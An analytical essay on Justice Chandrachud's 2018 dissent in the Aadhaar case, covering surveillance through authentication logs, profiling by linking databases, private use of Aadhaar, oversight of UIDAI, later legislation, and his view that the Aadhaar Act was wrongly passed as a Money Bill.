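# D. Y. Chandrachud's 2018 dissent in the Aadhaar case: surveillance, profiling and the linking of databases

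## Aadhaar, the court case and how the judges divided

Aadhaar is India's national biometric identity scheme. It gives each resident who enrols a twelve-digit number linked to their fingerprints, iris scans, photograph and basic personal details. A government body, the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), runs the scheme and holds the records. On 26 September 2018, in *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India*, the Supreme Court upheld most of the scheme by four judges to one. The dissenter, D. Y. Chandrachud, would have struck down all of it. He held that Aadhaar exposed people to tracking and profiling, that it made welfare depend on matching technology that sometimes fails, and that Parliament had passed the governing law by the wrong procedure.

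More than a billion people had enrolled in Aadhaar by the time of the ruling. A 2012 test for UIDAI found that the system could sustain a million identity checks an hour. According to IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026), the system was handling about 100 million checks a day by September 2026, and UIDAI was preparing for 250 to 300 million.

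### How one authentication works

To enrol, a resident gives an enrolment agency, which may be a private firm, their name, date of birth, gender and address. The operator photographs them and scans their ten fingerprints and both irises. The agency encrypts the data and sends it to the central repository, which stores every Aadhaar number and the details linked to it. UIDAI's software compares the new biometrics with those of everyone already enrolled and flags the application if any finger or iris matches. By March 2018 UIDAI had rejected 69.1 million applications as duplicates. It told the Court that many came from people who had applied again because they had lost their card or were tired of waiting for it to arrive by post.

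Authentication is the everyday use of the system, and it is a much smaller technical task than searching a billion records. The software only has to decide whether the person at the counter is the holder of one particular number.

A woman collecting subsidised grain gives her Aadhaar number and puts a finger on a reader. Software in the reader signs the scan, as evidence that it came from a live finger and not a stored image, and then encrypts it. Her number and the encrypted scan go to the server of the requesting entity, the agency or company that submits a person's details for checking. That server sends them to the central repository through a licensed intermediary called an authentication service agency. The repository's system looks up her number, compares the new print with the one on file and returns a digitally signed yes or no. In a fuller version called e-KYC (for "know your customer"),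 the reply also includes her personal details and photograph, but never her fingerprints or iris scans.

Besides fingerprints, the 2016 regulations allowed authentication by an iris scan, a one-time code sent to a phone, or a match on name and address. UIDAI has since added face authentication, and in September 2026 it released face-matching software that partner banks and businesses can run themselves, as described in Business Today's *UIDAI launches new face authentication software development kit to ease Aadhaar access* (2026).

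UIDAI and the requesting entity each keep a record of the exchange, and one of the main disputes in the case was over what somebody could learn from those records.

### From an executive order to a five-judge bench

The government built most of Aadhaar without a statute. It set up UIDAI as an office attached to the Planning Commission through an executive notification of 28 January 2009, and enrolment began in September 2010. In 2012 K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired high court judge, and Pravesh Khanna petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing that the scheme violated a right to privacy.

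While that petition was pending, the Court tried to limit the scheme with interim orders. In September 2013 two judges directed that nobody should suffer for lack of an Aadhaar card. In August 2015 three judges confined its use to food rations, kerosene and cooking gas. Two months later a bench of five added pensions, a bank-account scheme and the provident fund to the permitted uses, and repeated that enrolment was "purely voluntary" until the Court had decided the case.

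The government first argued that India's Constitution contained no fundamental right to privacy. It relied on *M. P. Sharma*, an eight-judge decision of 1954, and dismissed the many later rulings in favour of privacy as decisions by smaller benches that had no power to depart from it. Only a larger bench could settle the conflict, so the question went from three judges to five and then to nine. Supreme Court Observer's *Fundamental Right to Privacy* dates the last referral to 18 July 2017 and the judgment to 24 August. All nine judges held that privacy is a fundamental right, and they overruled *M. P. Sharma*.

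Chandrachud wrote the lead opinion in that 2017 privacy judgment, for himself and three colleagues. In a part that bears directly on Aadhaar, he rejected the old argument that poor people need economic welfare and can do without civil and political rights. He thought governments had used that argument to excuse some of their worst abuses. In his view, people who depend on the state for food have as much claim to privacy as anyone else.

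Parliament had meanwhile passed the Aadhaar Act, giving the scheme the statute it had lacked. The Act received the President's assent on 25 March 2016. It was passed as a Money Bill, which the upper house cannot amend or reject. Puttaswamy and Khanna challenged the Act as well. The Court heard 31 petitions, including theirs, on 38 days between 17 January and 10 May 2018. The Attorney General said this was the second-longest hearing in the Court's history, after the *Kesavananda Bharati* case of 1973 (Rediff, *SC reserves order on pleas challenging Aadhaar*, 2018).

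Much of the factual record came from UIDAI. Its chief executive, Ajay Bhushan Pandey, explained the system to the judges with a slide presentation, and the majority's findings on security cite his slides by number. The petitioners' lawyers questioned him after the presentation, which was some check on UIDAI's account, but not the independent technical examination that a trial with rival experts might have produced.

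### Where the judges parted

Five judges heard the case: Chief Justice Dipak Misra, A. K. Sikri, A. M. Khanwilkar, Chandrachud and Ashok Bhushan. Sikri wrote the majority opinion for himself, Misra and Khanwilkar. Bhushan wrote a separate opinion agreeing with most of it.

All of them worked from the 2017 judgment, under which the state may limit privacy only through a law, for a legitimate aim, and proportionately. Sikri divided proportionality into four stages:

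1. The measure must have a legitimate goal.
2. It must be a suitable means of furthering that goal.
3. No less restrictive alternative may be equally effective (the necessity stage).
4. Its effect on the person who holds the right must not be disproportionate (the balancing stage).

Chandrachud accepted that the state needs some system of identification if welfare is to reach the people entitled to it, and that preventing its diversion to others is a legitimate aim. His objections concerned the last two stages.

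On necessity, Sikri reasoned that a person can obtain several ration cards or tax cards under different names, but the biometric check at enrolment prevents anyone from getting a second Aadhaar number. He saw no less intrusive method that would work as well. Chandrachud instead placed the burden of proof on the government, which he found had not shown that less intrusive identification would fail. Who bears the burden matters because challengers would nearly always lose if they had to produce a working alternative to a system of a billion people. To rule out the alternatives, the government would need solid evidence of how much welfare money was being lost to fake identities.

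That evidence was in dispute. UIDAI told the Court that, according to several reports, almost half of all subsidies had been going to fakes and duplicates. *Questions of Fact* (2018), a study from the French research institute Ifri, argued that welfare researchers had largely refuted the government's case on leakage. The majority itself directed that nobody entitled to a benefit should lose it because a fingerprint or iris scan failed, and that officials should identify such people by other means. So other means do work for some recipients. The majority assumed that they could not work for everyone without letting the duplicates back in, and Chandrachud wanted proof of that.

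The judges' views on balancing follow from this. Sikri weighed two parts of a person's dignity, her control over her own information and her access to food and shelter, and found the loss of privacy minimal compared with the gain. Chandrachud answered that the state had not shown that providing food and shelter required any sacrifice of privacy. His answer seems logically stronger, since privacy and food compete only if Aadhaar is the only adequate way to deliver the food. But it depends on his position on necessity, so a reader who thinks Sikri was right about duplicate cards has little reason to accept it.

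### What Chandrachud wrote

The dissent takes up 481 of the 1,448 pages of the Supreme Court of India's ruling in *Justice K S Puttaswamy (Retd) & Anr Versus Union of India*, or about a third. The ruling is available in SFLC.in's *Full text of the 1448-page Aadhaar Judgement*.

Chandrachud opened his dissent by observing that the law developed when governments kept their records on paper, and that the limits of paper left people "the liberty of being obscure". Digital records and biometrics remove those limits. He therefore treated the case as one about power, asking how far technology has changed the role of the state and which parts of a person's life must stay closed to it. He also asked whether a technology that promises better welfare can violate basic freedoms and, if it can, how a court should strike the balance. He granted that efficiency matters in government, but warned that a society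 which lets efficiency override fundamental freedoms risks drifting towards authoritarian rule.

His conclusions list fourteen reasons why Aadhaar fails the test of proportionality. Several concern stored logs and the linking of databases, while others concern accountability and do not depend on any view of the technology. UIDAI ran the scheme, monitored it, investigated breaches and handled grievances, with no independent regulator above it. Under Section 47 of the Act, a court could take up an offence only if UIDAI or someone it had authorised complained, so a person whose data UIDAI itself had mishandled would have needed UIDAI to start the prosecution.

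He also objected that UIDAI did not own the source code of the software that checks for duplicates. The code belonged to a foreign company, L-1 Identity Solutions, and an early contract entitled that company to access residents' personal information without their consent. UIDAI said that its vendors supplied only software and services, and that the data never left its own secure premises. This does not contradict the contract, because UIDAI was describing what happened in practice rather than what the contract permitted. Chandrachud thought the protection of 1.2 billion people's data should not rest on the terms of an ordinary contract.

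### The result, point by point

The judges divided four to one but agreed on several points. All five rejected the government circular that made people link their mobile numbers to Aadhaar, and the part of Section 57 that let private parties use Aadhaar under a mere contract. Bhushan alone would have kept the rule linking bank accounts to Aadhaar, as SCC Online notes. He would also have left Section 47 and the disclosure rules in Section 33 unchanged. The middle column below gives the holdings in Sikri's opinion.

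| Issue | Majority | Chandrachud |
|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar Act as a whole | Upheld | Struck down, with its rules and regulations |
| Passage as a Money Bill | Upheld | Held unconstitutional |
| Section 7: Aadhaar as a condition of welfare | Upheld, but only for welfare schemes aimed at deprived groups and paid from central funds | Held arbitrary, because "benefits" and "services" could cover almost any dealing with the state |
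| Section 57: use "for any purpose" | Struck down private use under contract; required a law behind any other use | Struck down |
| UIDAI's authentication records | Cut storage to six months by striking down a further five-year archive; rejected the rule on metadata as it stood | Held that the storage broke the principle of keeping no more data than necessary |
| Section 33(2): disclosure for national security | Struck down as worded; wanted a more senior officer and a judge involved | Objected that it set no substantive limits |
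| Section 47: who may complain of an offence | Called for an amendment to include victims | Held arbitrary |
| Linking to tax numbers | Upheld | Held that it fell with the Act |
| Linking to bank accounts | Struck down | Struck down, leaving the government free to draft a narrower rule |
| Linking to mobile numbers | Struck down | Struck down; ordered telecom companies to delete the data at once |
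| Section 59: enrolments before the Act | Upheld | Refused to validate them |
| Breach of the interim orders | Found none | Held that the government should have asked the Court to vary them |

The majority held that enrolling a child requires a parent's consent, that schools may not demand Aadhaar for admission, and that children may leave the scheme when they come of age. It also urged the government to enact a strong data protection law.

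Chandrachud went much further in his final orders, declaring the entire programme unconstitutional from 2009 onwards. Under Article 142 of the Constitution, he directed the government to keep the existing data for one year but not use it "for any purpose whatsoever". If Parliament had not passed a new law in line with his judgment by the end of that year, the government was to destroy the data. Read literally, these orders would have stopped authentication on the day of the ruling, including for people who were drawing rations through it.

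### The legal force of a dissent

None of this took effect, because a dissent is not binding. Indian Kanoon's *Article 145(5) in Constitution of India* states that the Supreme Court may deliver a judgment only if a majority of the judges who heard the case agree, though a judge who disagrees may deliver a dissent. Lawyers can cite a dissent, and later judges can adopt its reasoning.

A dissent also does not weaken the ruling it opposes. The Supreme Court judge Hemant Gupta (2022), in *Justice Gupta Concurring Opinion*, explained that a decision's authority depends on how many judges sat, not how many agreed. The Aadhaar ruling therefore binds later benches of five or fewer just as if Chandrachud had joined it. Another bench of five may express doubt about the ruling and ask for a larger bench, but only the larger bench can overrule it.

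Under the rule, seven judges who split four to three can overrule six who were unanimous. One of the older opinions that Gupta quotes with approval accepts this odd result as a necessary drawback of the system. A bench of seven could likewise adopt Chandrachud's view of Aadhaar by a single vote, even though, across the two benches, seven judges would have rejected that view and only five accepted it.

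## Tracking and profiling through logs and linked databases

Chandrachud's argument about surveillance (paragraphs 226 to 249 of the dissent) starts with the records that each authentication creates. Under the 2016 regulations, three parties kept these records.

| Who kept the record | What it contained | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting entity | Aadhaar number, details of the request and the reply, proof of consent | Two years, then at least five in an archive |
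| Authentication service agency | Name of the requesting entity, details of the request and the reply, but no Aadhaar number or device data | Two years, then at least five in an archive |
| UIDAI | The whole request, including the encrypted biometrics, plus the reply and metadata such as the device code | Six months, then five years in an archive |

A bank that checked a customer in January 2017 would therefore have kept the entry until at least January 2024, and UIDAI would have kept its own record until mid-2022. The Act barred UIDAI from recording why a person had authenticated, but the requesting entity would normally know the reason. A ration office, for example, would know that the person had come for rations.

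### From a device code to a place

Chandrachud's main evidence on tracking came from Manindra Agrawal, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur who sat on two of UIDAI's technical committees. In a report of 4 March 2018, Agrawal considered what would happen if each of Aadhaar's four databases leaked. One holds names, addresses and other personal details with the Aadhaar number. Another pairs each Aadhaar number with an unrelated reference number, and a third stores biometrics under the reference number alone, so a thief who stole only the biometrics could not tell whose they were. The fourth is the verification log, which by Agrawal's account covered five years of identity checks and stored the biometric data, Aadhaar number and device code for each check.

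Agrawal assessed the verification log by what he called differential privacy, meaning the change in people's privacy when a new system is introduced and all else stays the same. (Computer scientists normally use the term for a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person.) He judged that the log reduced privacy. Other technology could already show a person's current location, he argued, but without the log nobody could reconstruct where that person had been over five years. He concluded that UIDAI must keep the log secure.

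Chandrachud concluded that it was possible to track people through the Aadhaar database. This goes further than Agrawal, who was writing about a leak. His conclusion is reasonable up to a point, because if a thief could use a log to trace someone's movements, its lawful keeper could too. But the keeper would also need to know where each device was, and UIDAI told the Court that it did not. It said it received codes for the device, the requesting entity and the service agency, but not the device's IP address (its address on the internet), its GPS position or the name of its operator.

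Chandrachud answered that every device on the internet has an IP address, from which its location "can easily be traced". He pointed out that the regulations let UIDAI store server configurations, and suggested in a footnote that these could include an IP address. This is the weakest part of his reasoning, because a request reaches the repository through the requesting entity's server and then the service agency's, so the address that arrives would ordinarily belong to a server and not to the device in the shop. In *A judgment without aadhaar*, Subhashis Banerjee (2018), a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, objected that Chandrachud had given no theoretical basis for the claim and had read Agrawal's affidavit selectively. Banerjee thought that old metadata would leave a person's location uncertain unless somebody had explicitly recorded it. Agrawal does not appear to have commented publicly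 on Chandrachud's use of his report.

The device code is better evidence for the same conclusion. A fingerprint reader in a ration shop usually stays there, and the department that installed it knows the address. Anyone who has both the log and the list of devices can place a cardholder at that counter at a particular minute. UIDAI's denial was about what UIDAI itself received, and the agencies it supervised could hold the missing information. Its chief executive, Ajay Bhushan Pandey, told the judges that those agencies kept every detail except the biometrics, according to Governance Now's *Authentication agencies keep Aadhaar transaction details minus biometrics* (2018). UIDAI also admitted that banks and telecom companies might store extra information to prevent fraud. Together, these records would show intermittently where a person had proved their identity. This is much less than continuous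 tracking, but the record would be fullest for people who authenticate every month to collect food rations.

Pandey gave the Court his own authentication log to show how well the scheme's design protected privacy. HuffPost India's *UIDAI CEO Gave The Supreme Court His Aadhaar Logs* (2018) describes how the software developer Anand Venkatanarayanan found clues in six months of entries to Pandey's movements, his phone company and the banks where he had accounts. ThePrint's *Aadhaar authentication failure in Supreme Court is a fake issue*, which defends the scheme, replied that Pandey had chosen to share the log, and that otherwise the Act allowed disclosure only by court order or on national security grounds. That is a fair answer on who may see a log, but it does not address Venkatanarayanan's findings about the contents.

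The majority thought the threat of real-time surveillance and profiling "may be far-fetched", as quoted in People's Archive of Rural India's *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) and another versus Union of India and others*. It accepted that authentication collected neither purpose nor location, but it still cut UIDAI's storage to six months. Firstpost's *India's digital journey to accelerate with stronger safeguards* (2018) reported that UIDAI had begun deleting older entries by November 2018. This removed most of the harm that Agrawal had identified, which came from keeping five years of history in one place. But the log that exposed Pandey also covered six months. Regulation 27(1), which the majority struck down, governed only UIDAI's copy, while the requesting entities' logs came under Regulation 18, which set longer periods.

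Banerjee saw no real purpose in the six-month limit, which he said made it harder to audit the system and diagnose faults. He wanted strict control over who could read the logs. Deleting entries does make auditing harder, but deleted entries cannot leak even if people fail to enforce the access rules. The rules on disclosure for national security have changed little since 2018. Parliament's 2019 amendment to the Act raised the rank of the officer who approves disclosures from Joint Secretary to Secretary, but did not add the judge the majority had wanted.

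The logs have grown to about 18 billion entries over six months, at 100 million authentications a day. Since 1 October 2026, people have had to authenticate biometrically for refills of subsidised cooking gas, so each refill now adds a dated entry (Burt, 2026, *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory*).

### One number in many databases

Chandrachud was more worried about what happened outside the central repository. During the hearings he called Aadhaar's interface with the outside world "the area of concern", according to SCC Online's *Aadhaar Hearing [Day 29]* (2018). Government offices and companies were entering people's Aadhaar numbers in their databases (known as "seeding"), and a shared number makes separate databases easy to join. In a 2010 paper on privacy legislation, which the dissent quotes, the government's own officials had predicted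 that the number would become the "common thread" linking agencies' databases and that the existing separation between them would vanish.

Chandrachud's main example is manual scavenging, the illegal practice of making people clear human waste by hand. The work falls mostly to Dalits, the castes at the bottom of the caste order. Section 2(k) of the Act keeps caste, religion, income and medical history out of the central repository. But if officials rescue a woman from this work and she applies for a rehabilitation scheme that requires Aadhaar, the scheme's database will list her Aadhaar number among those of former manual scavengers. The repository still holds nothing about her caste, but anyone who reads the list can guess it. If her bank and her children's school hold the same number, someone with access to their databases can match her records exactly. Mandatory linking therefore creates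 the record that Section 2(k) was meant to prevent, and in his view it permanently attaches the stigma to her identity.

The scheme would need a list of its beneficiaries even if Aadhaar did not exist. Aadhaar adds the exact match, and defenders of the system dispute how much that matters. R. S. Sharma, UIDAI's first director general, argued that aggregation was a risk "with or without Aadhaar" and that responsibility lay with whoever collected the data (Sharma (2017), in *Don’t panic, your Aadhaar is safe, writes RS Sharma*). Banerjee agreed about the risk. He wrote that officials could almost certainly still link people through phone numbers and personal details if they deleted every Aadhaar number from these databases. This criticism is awkward for the dissent, which relies on a 2017 article that Banerjee co-wrote. That article warned that a single identifier used everywhere would make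 it easier to profile people across services.

But the objection is hard to reconcile with the case for Aadhaar. The majority upheld the scheme because it thought only biometrics could expose people who held several ration cards under different names. If names and phone numbers identify people that poorly, an exact common number must make linking much easier. The two positions do not flatly contradict each other, since an advertiser can tolerate mistaken matches that a ration office cannot. Still, a government can hardly claim that the number adds nothing to profiling if it also calls the number indispensable for finding duplicates.

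The majority replied that information stayed in separate "silos" and that the law prohibited merging them. Justice Sikri reasoned that the structure made it "very difficult to create the profile of a person", as quoted in The Hindu's *Aadhaar gets thumbs up from Supreme Court*. This reply is about UIDAI's records, but the manual scavenger's profile would come from databases that UIDAI does not run. Chandrachud accepted that the state may collect and use data, but in addition to a prohibition he wanted "provable guarantees" that nobody could use it for unapproved purposes.

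Several state governments had already built something close to what Chandrachud feared. Their state resident data hubs combined information about residents, and the hubs' makers openly wanted a "360-degree view" of each person. In ThePrint's *In Aadhaar, Supreme Court did not probe if it is a tool*, the legal scholars Madhav Khosla and Ananth Padmanabhan criticised the majority for never discussing the hubs, although the petitioners had raised them. They thought the judges had relied almost entirely on Pandey's presentation about security and efficiency, when a state bent on surveillance would also want its data secure and efficiently organised. Banerjee considered the hubs a clear overreach without legal backing, but he did not think that bad applications made Aadhaar itself unconstitutional. In his view, the Court should have struck down the hubs, rather than ignoring them as the majority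 did or invalidating the whole scheme as Chandrachud would have done.

Delhi is a 2026 example of this kind of linking. In August the city's government told departments to link all beneficiaries' records to their Aadhaar numbers and to keep the numbers in encrypted vaults. The Pioneer's *Delhi to roll out Aadhaar Data Vault system* (2026) adds that departments using the common vault cannot delete the numbers they store there. The same month, officials were considering a central database of families, probably linked to Aadhaar (Hindustan Times, *Member details, Aadhaar link likely*, 2026). A data hub that joins departmental databases is due to open in April 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Unified data hub to streamline welfare delivery to launch in April 2027* (2026).

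Delhi's plan has safeguards that the earlier practice lacked. Under a notification described in Business Standard's *Delhi govt notifies Aadhaar authentication for Unified Data Platform* (2026), officials must ask for consent, offer alternatives such as a passport or voter card, and serve people who refuse. These rules cover authentication but do not remove Aadhaar numbers that departments have already seeded in their databases, and those numbers matter more for profiling than authentication does. Encryption protects the numbers from outsiders, but a hub is useful only if officials can match records through it.

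### Section 57, private companies and voters

Function creep means using information for purposes other than the one it was collected for. Chandrachud thought biometrics made it especially tempting, because a fingerprint ties scattered records to one person. The Act's stated purpose was welfare, yet by 2018 the government had issued notifications under Section 7 for 252 schemes, including tuberculosis care and children's painting competitions. An abandoned 2010 bill would have created a committee to report every year on how widely people were using Aadhaar numbers. Parliament left that committee out of the 2016 Act and added Section 57, which let the state, companies and individuals use the number "for any purpose".

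Chandrachud feared that companies could exploit the data commercially without consent, and that the pattern of a person's authentications could help predict their choices. At the hearings he suggested that a hospital's count of a patient's authentications might interest insurers and drug companies. He then extended the argument to elections, where profiles could be used to influence voters. The hearings took place soon after reports that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data for political campaigns.

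Rakesh Dwivedi, defending the scheme, rejected the comparison. He told the judges that UIDAI had only "simple matching algorithms" and no learning algorithms, and that the Act did not authorise learning algorithms. Chandrachud cited no case of anyone using Aadhaar data to steer voters, and the verification log alone would be of little use for that. A campaign would need the information on income, caste and benefits in the linked databases. His point about elections therefore depends on his point about seeding and does little to strengthen it. Dwivedi's assurance is also dated. UIDAI's plans for the next ten years include AI-based fraud detection, according to Business Standard's *Aadhaar prepares to scale authentications to 300 million a day* (2026). Detecting fraud is a narrower task than profiling citizens, but it usually involves looking for patterns in people's transactions.

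All five judges rejected private use of Aadhaar based only on a contract, and Parliament has since restored much of that use through legislation. The 2019 amendment deleted Section 57, but it also let telecom companies and banks verify customers who chose to use Aadhaar, and allowed the government to prescribe further purposes "in the interest of State". Rules made in 2020 set out purposes for government bodies. In 2023 the government proposed opening the system to private companies whose use promoted "ease of living" or "better access to services". The Wire's *Govt’s Plan to Let Private Companies Access Aadhaar Data Has Potential for Mischief* reported that B. N. Srikrishna, a former Supreme Court judge, and Swapnil Kothari criticised the wording as vague and thought it might violate the 2018 ruling. The government adopted the change in January 2025.

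Unlike Section 57, the 2025 rules require official approval for each applicant and voluntary use by the customer. They also formally meet the majority's demand for a law. But almost any business can claim to make life easier, so the stated purposes exclude very little, and the real limit is the government's willingness to refuse an application. Private use keeps spreading. In November 2026 UIDAI announced paperless verification for hotel guests, hospital patients and gig workers, according to Punjabi Jagran's *ਹੋਟਲ ਚੈੱਕ-ਇਨ ਤੋਂ ਗਿਗ ਵਰਕਰਾਂ ਤੱਕ* (2026). This may help privacy in one respect, since hotels will collect fewer photocopies of Aadhaar cards.

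Voluntary use of Aadhaar may also become compulsory in practice. In an order of 20 July 2026, the Supreme Court of India (2026) recorded a complaint about APAAR, a student identity scheme that the government describes as optional. The lawyer Indira Jaising argued that schools were threatening to refuse admission or exam registration unless parents handed over their children's Aadhaar details. If that is true, the schools are ignoring a limit that the majority itself set in 2018.

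### Foreign software and a regulator that supervises itself

UIDAI licensed its matching software and the source code was foreign-owned, but that alone is a weak ground for striking down a statute. Banerjee said such licences were routine and did not usually give the vendor free access to the data. Dwivedi told the Court that UIDAI owned the servers and that technicians got access only when something went wrong.

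The contract with L-1 Identity Solutions, dated 24 August 2010, is more worrying because Clause 15 gave the company access to residents' personal information and let it retain the data for up to seven years. The same clause gave UIDAI sole ownership of the data, and another barred L-1 from carrying storage devices out of UIDAI's sites without written permission. Chandrachud added that L-1's promise to compensate UIDAI could not make up for a leak affecting 1.2 billion people. The compensation clause he quoted concerns piracy and breaches of software licences and does not clearly cover leaked personal data, so the contract may have offered even less protection than he assumed.

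Chandrachud objected that UIDAI supervised itself, an argument that did not depend on any technical claim. In 2018 the bodies it had to monitor included 755 enrolment agencies. People could ask to see their own information but had no right to it, and the Act did not say who was liable if UIDAI broke the rules. Criminal penalties could not make up for this, he argued, because most violations of data rules are small and do serious harm only when they add up. He wanted an independent authority, answerable to Parliament, to set standards and check compliance before anything went wrong.

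The 2019 amendment let individuals complain to a court about several of the offences in the Act, as the majority had asked. Parliament passed the data protection law that the majority had urged, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, in August 2023. In November 2025 the government announced a timetable for bringing it into effect in stages. The provisions setting up a Data Protection Board began at once, those on registered intermediaries that manage consent were due a year later, and most duties on organisations that hold data were due to begin in May 2027. On that timetable, Aadhaar will have operated for almost nine years after the ruling before the main protections apply.

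The Board falls short of what Chandrachud asked for. The 2023 Act describes it as independent, but the central government appoints its members for renewable two-year terms. The government also writes the rules, while the Board mostly responds to complaints and reported breaches. The Board can impose heavy fines, which go to the state. Victims receive no compensation under the Act, although Chandrachud considered it essential.

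The exemptions for the state matter most for linked databases. Section 17 lets the central government exempt any state body from the Act on grounds such as security and public order. It also frees state bodies from the general duty to erase data they no longer need. Section 7 of the Act (not of the Aadhaar Act) lets a state body reuse information a person gave for one benefit to provide another, without asking for consent again. A hub like Delhi's would therefore have a legal basis for much the same kind of linking as that done by the state resident data hubs, which lacked that basis in 2018.

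## Why the dissent held that the Aadhaar Act was not a Money Bill

Chandrachud also held that the government had taken the bill through Parliament by a procedure reserved for taxing and spending, and that this alone made the whole Act void, regardless of how Aadhaar worked.

An ordinary bill needs the consent of both houses. If they disagree, the President can summon a joint sitting, at which the members of both houses vote together. A Money Bill needs only the Lok Sabha's consent. The Rajya Sabha has fourteen days to recommend changes, which the Lok Sabha can reject. The Speaker, who presides over the Lok Sabha, certifies which bills are Money Bills, and under Article 110(3) that decision "shall be final". In March 2016 the governing alliance controlled the Lok Sabha but was in a minority in the Rajya Sabha, according to Down To Earth's *Aadhaar bill finally becomes law*. It therefore stood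 to gain from the certificate.

### The amendments of March 2016

The Lok Sabha passed the bill on 11 March, eight days after the government introduced it, according to SFLC.in's *How Parliament Debated the Aadhaar Bill, 2016*. The Rajya Sabha debated it for almost five hours on 16 March. Jairam Ramesh, an opposition member and former minister, told the house that it was knocking "a nail into the coffin of the Upper House", in the official record of the Rajya Sabha (2016). He moved nine amendments. The opposition forced votes on five of them and won by 76 to 64, Business Standard reported. The five amendments would have:

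- let people leave the scheme and have their numbers deleted;
- kept Aadhaar voluntary for people claiming benefits;
- allowed disclosure of personal data for public safety or a public emergency, instead of for "national security";
- added the anti-corruption commissioner or the national auditor to the committee that reviews such disclosures;
- deleted Section 57, which let private parties use Aadhaar.

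The Lok Sabha rejected all five amendments the same evening, within about an hour, according to The Wire's *Three Rajya Sabha Amendments That Will Shape the Aadhaar Debate*. The finance minister, Arun Jaitley, gave the government's reasons in *Why the Lok Sabha did not adopt amendments to the Aadhaar Bill*. He thought that neither the commissioner nor the auditor had anything to do with national security. He argued that Section 57 merely preserved other laws that allowed the use of Aadhaar, and that deleting it would have overruled future laws, which a Money Bill could not do.

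Jaitley's account of Section 57 left out the use of Aadhaar under private contracts, which all five judges later rejected. The majority also struck down the national security clause, so the Rajya Sabha had identified two of the provisions that failed in court. An ordinary bill might still have become law unchanged through a joint sitting, but the government would have had to win the vote there or bargain with the opposition.

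### Can a court review the Speaker's certificate?

Before Chandrachud could examine the bill, he had to decide whether courts could review the Speaker's "final" decision that it was a Money Bill. In two earlier cases, *Mohd. Saeed Siddiqui* and *Yogendra Kumar Jaiswal*, the Supreme Court had held that the Speaker's decision was not reviewable. The Attorney General took the same position in May 2016, when Ramesh challenged the Speaker's certificate in court (Legally India's *SC hears the Aadhaar #NotAMoneyBill Challenge*).

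Chandrachud read Article 110(3) as making the Speaker's decision that a bill is a Money Bill final for the Rajya Sabha and the President, but not for the courts. Article 122 protects proceedings in Parliament only from challenges based on an "irregularity of procedure". In his view, a wrong certificate is a much more serious defect because it takes away a power that the Constitution gives the Rajya Sabha.

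Chandrachud and the other judges largely agreed that courts could review the Speaker's certificate. Bhushan said a court could intervene if the certificate clearly breached the Constitution, and Sikri accepted that review was possible "under certain circumstances". Chandrachud went further only in declaring the two earlier rulings overruled, which he could not do alone.

### What "only" excludes

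Under Article 110(1), a bill is a Money Bill if it contains "only provisions dealing with" seven listed matters. The first six, clauses (a) to (f), cover taxes, government borrowing and the handling of public funds. Clause (g) adds anything incidental to those six.

Chandrachud read "only" literally, so that a single provision on any other subject would disqualify the bill. He accused the Attorney General of wanting to move "only" before "if", so that a bill would qualify if it had some financial provisions, whatever else it contained. He also read clause (g) narrowly, as requiring a provision to be incidental to one of the six listed matters and not merely to the rest of the bill. Otherwise, a government could put one financial section into any bill and call everything else incidental to it.

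The drafting history supports Chandrachud. On 20 May 1949 Ghanshyam Singh Gupta, a member of the Constituent Assembly, proposed deleting "only" from the draft article. He called the word "dangerous" because, under that wording, a bill that imposed a tax and also did something else would not be a Money Bill. The Assembly rejected the amendment on 8 June. Members may have had unrecorded reasons for doing so, but Gupta had told them what would follow if they kept the word.

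Under Article 117 of the Constitution, a bill that combines financial provisions with other matters is a Financial Bill. It must be introduced in the Lok Sabha on the President's recommendation, but the Rajya Sabha can still amend or reject it. The government could have introduced the Aadhaar legislation as a Financial Bill.

The Attorney General's main answer was that the Act was a Money Bill in its "pith and substance". Indian courts use this doctrine to decide whether a law falls within the powers of the central or the state legislatures. They look at the law's main subject and allow minor intrusions on other subjects. Chandrachud replied that the doctrine did not apply to Money Bills. A two-judge bench had once said that it applied wherever a court had to decide if a law fell within a particular legislative power, but he dismissed this rather quickly as a remark about the division of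 powers. His distinction is still sound, because the lists of central and state powers inevitably overlap and courts have to tolerate some intrusion, whereas the word "only" in the definition of a Money Bill allows none.

### Section 7 and the rest of the Act

The government's case depended on Section 7, which lets it require Aadhaar for benefits paid from the Consolidated Fund of India, the central government's main account. Article 110(1)(e) covers provisions that declare an expenditure to be "charged" on that fund or increase the amount charged. Chandrachud observed that Section 7 does neither. It adds a condition for receiving existing benefits.

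Chandrachud wrote as if the benefits were already charged on the Consolidated Fund of India, which conceded more to the government than he needed to. In the Constitution, "charged" expenditure is spending that Parliament does not vote on each year, such as the salaries of Supreme Court judges. Parliament ordinarily does vote on welfare spending.

He then assumed, for the sake of argument, that Section 7 did qualify under Article 110. Even so, the Act contained dozens of sections on other subjects. They set out how residents enrol, established UIDAI, required consent to authentication, protected data and governed its disclosure, and created criminal offences. Section 57 was the hardest to defend, because a company checking a customer's identity spends no public money. He thought "no stretch of logic" could bring it within Article 110.

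Courts can often strike down an invalid section and leave the rest of an Act in force. Chandrachud held that they could not do so here, because the defect was in how Parliament had passed the bill. If the Speaker had classified it correctly, the Rajya Sabha could have amended or rejected any clause, including the financial ones.

That reasoning would be awkward to apply to India's annual Finance Acts, which set taxes and sometimes include unrelated provisions. If one unrelated provision disqualifies a whole bill and courts cannot sever it, that provision could invalidate a year's taxes. Chandrachud considered such an Act in 2019, and his conclusion concerned only the part on tribunals.

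### The 2010 bill and "fraud on the Constitution"

The previous government had introduced its Aadhaar legislation, the National Identification Authority of India Bill, as an ordinary bill in the Rajya Sabha on 3 December 2010. A Money Bill cannot be introduced in that house. A committee of 21 members from the Lok Sabha and ten from the Rajya Sabha examined the bill for a year and rejected it. The committee wanted a data protection law first, because without one it would be hard to deal with surveillance, profiling and the linking of databases. It also complained that nobody had done a full feasibility study or compared the cost of Aadhaar with the cost of existing forms of identity. The new government withdrew the bill on 3 March 2016, the day it introduced its own in the Lok Sabha.

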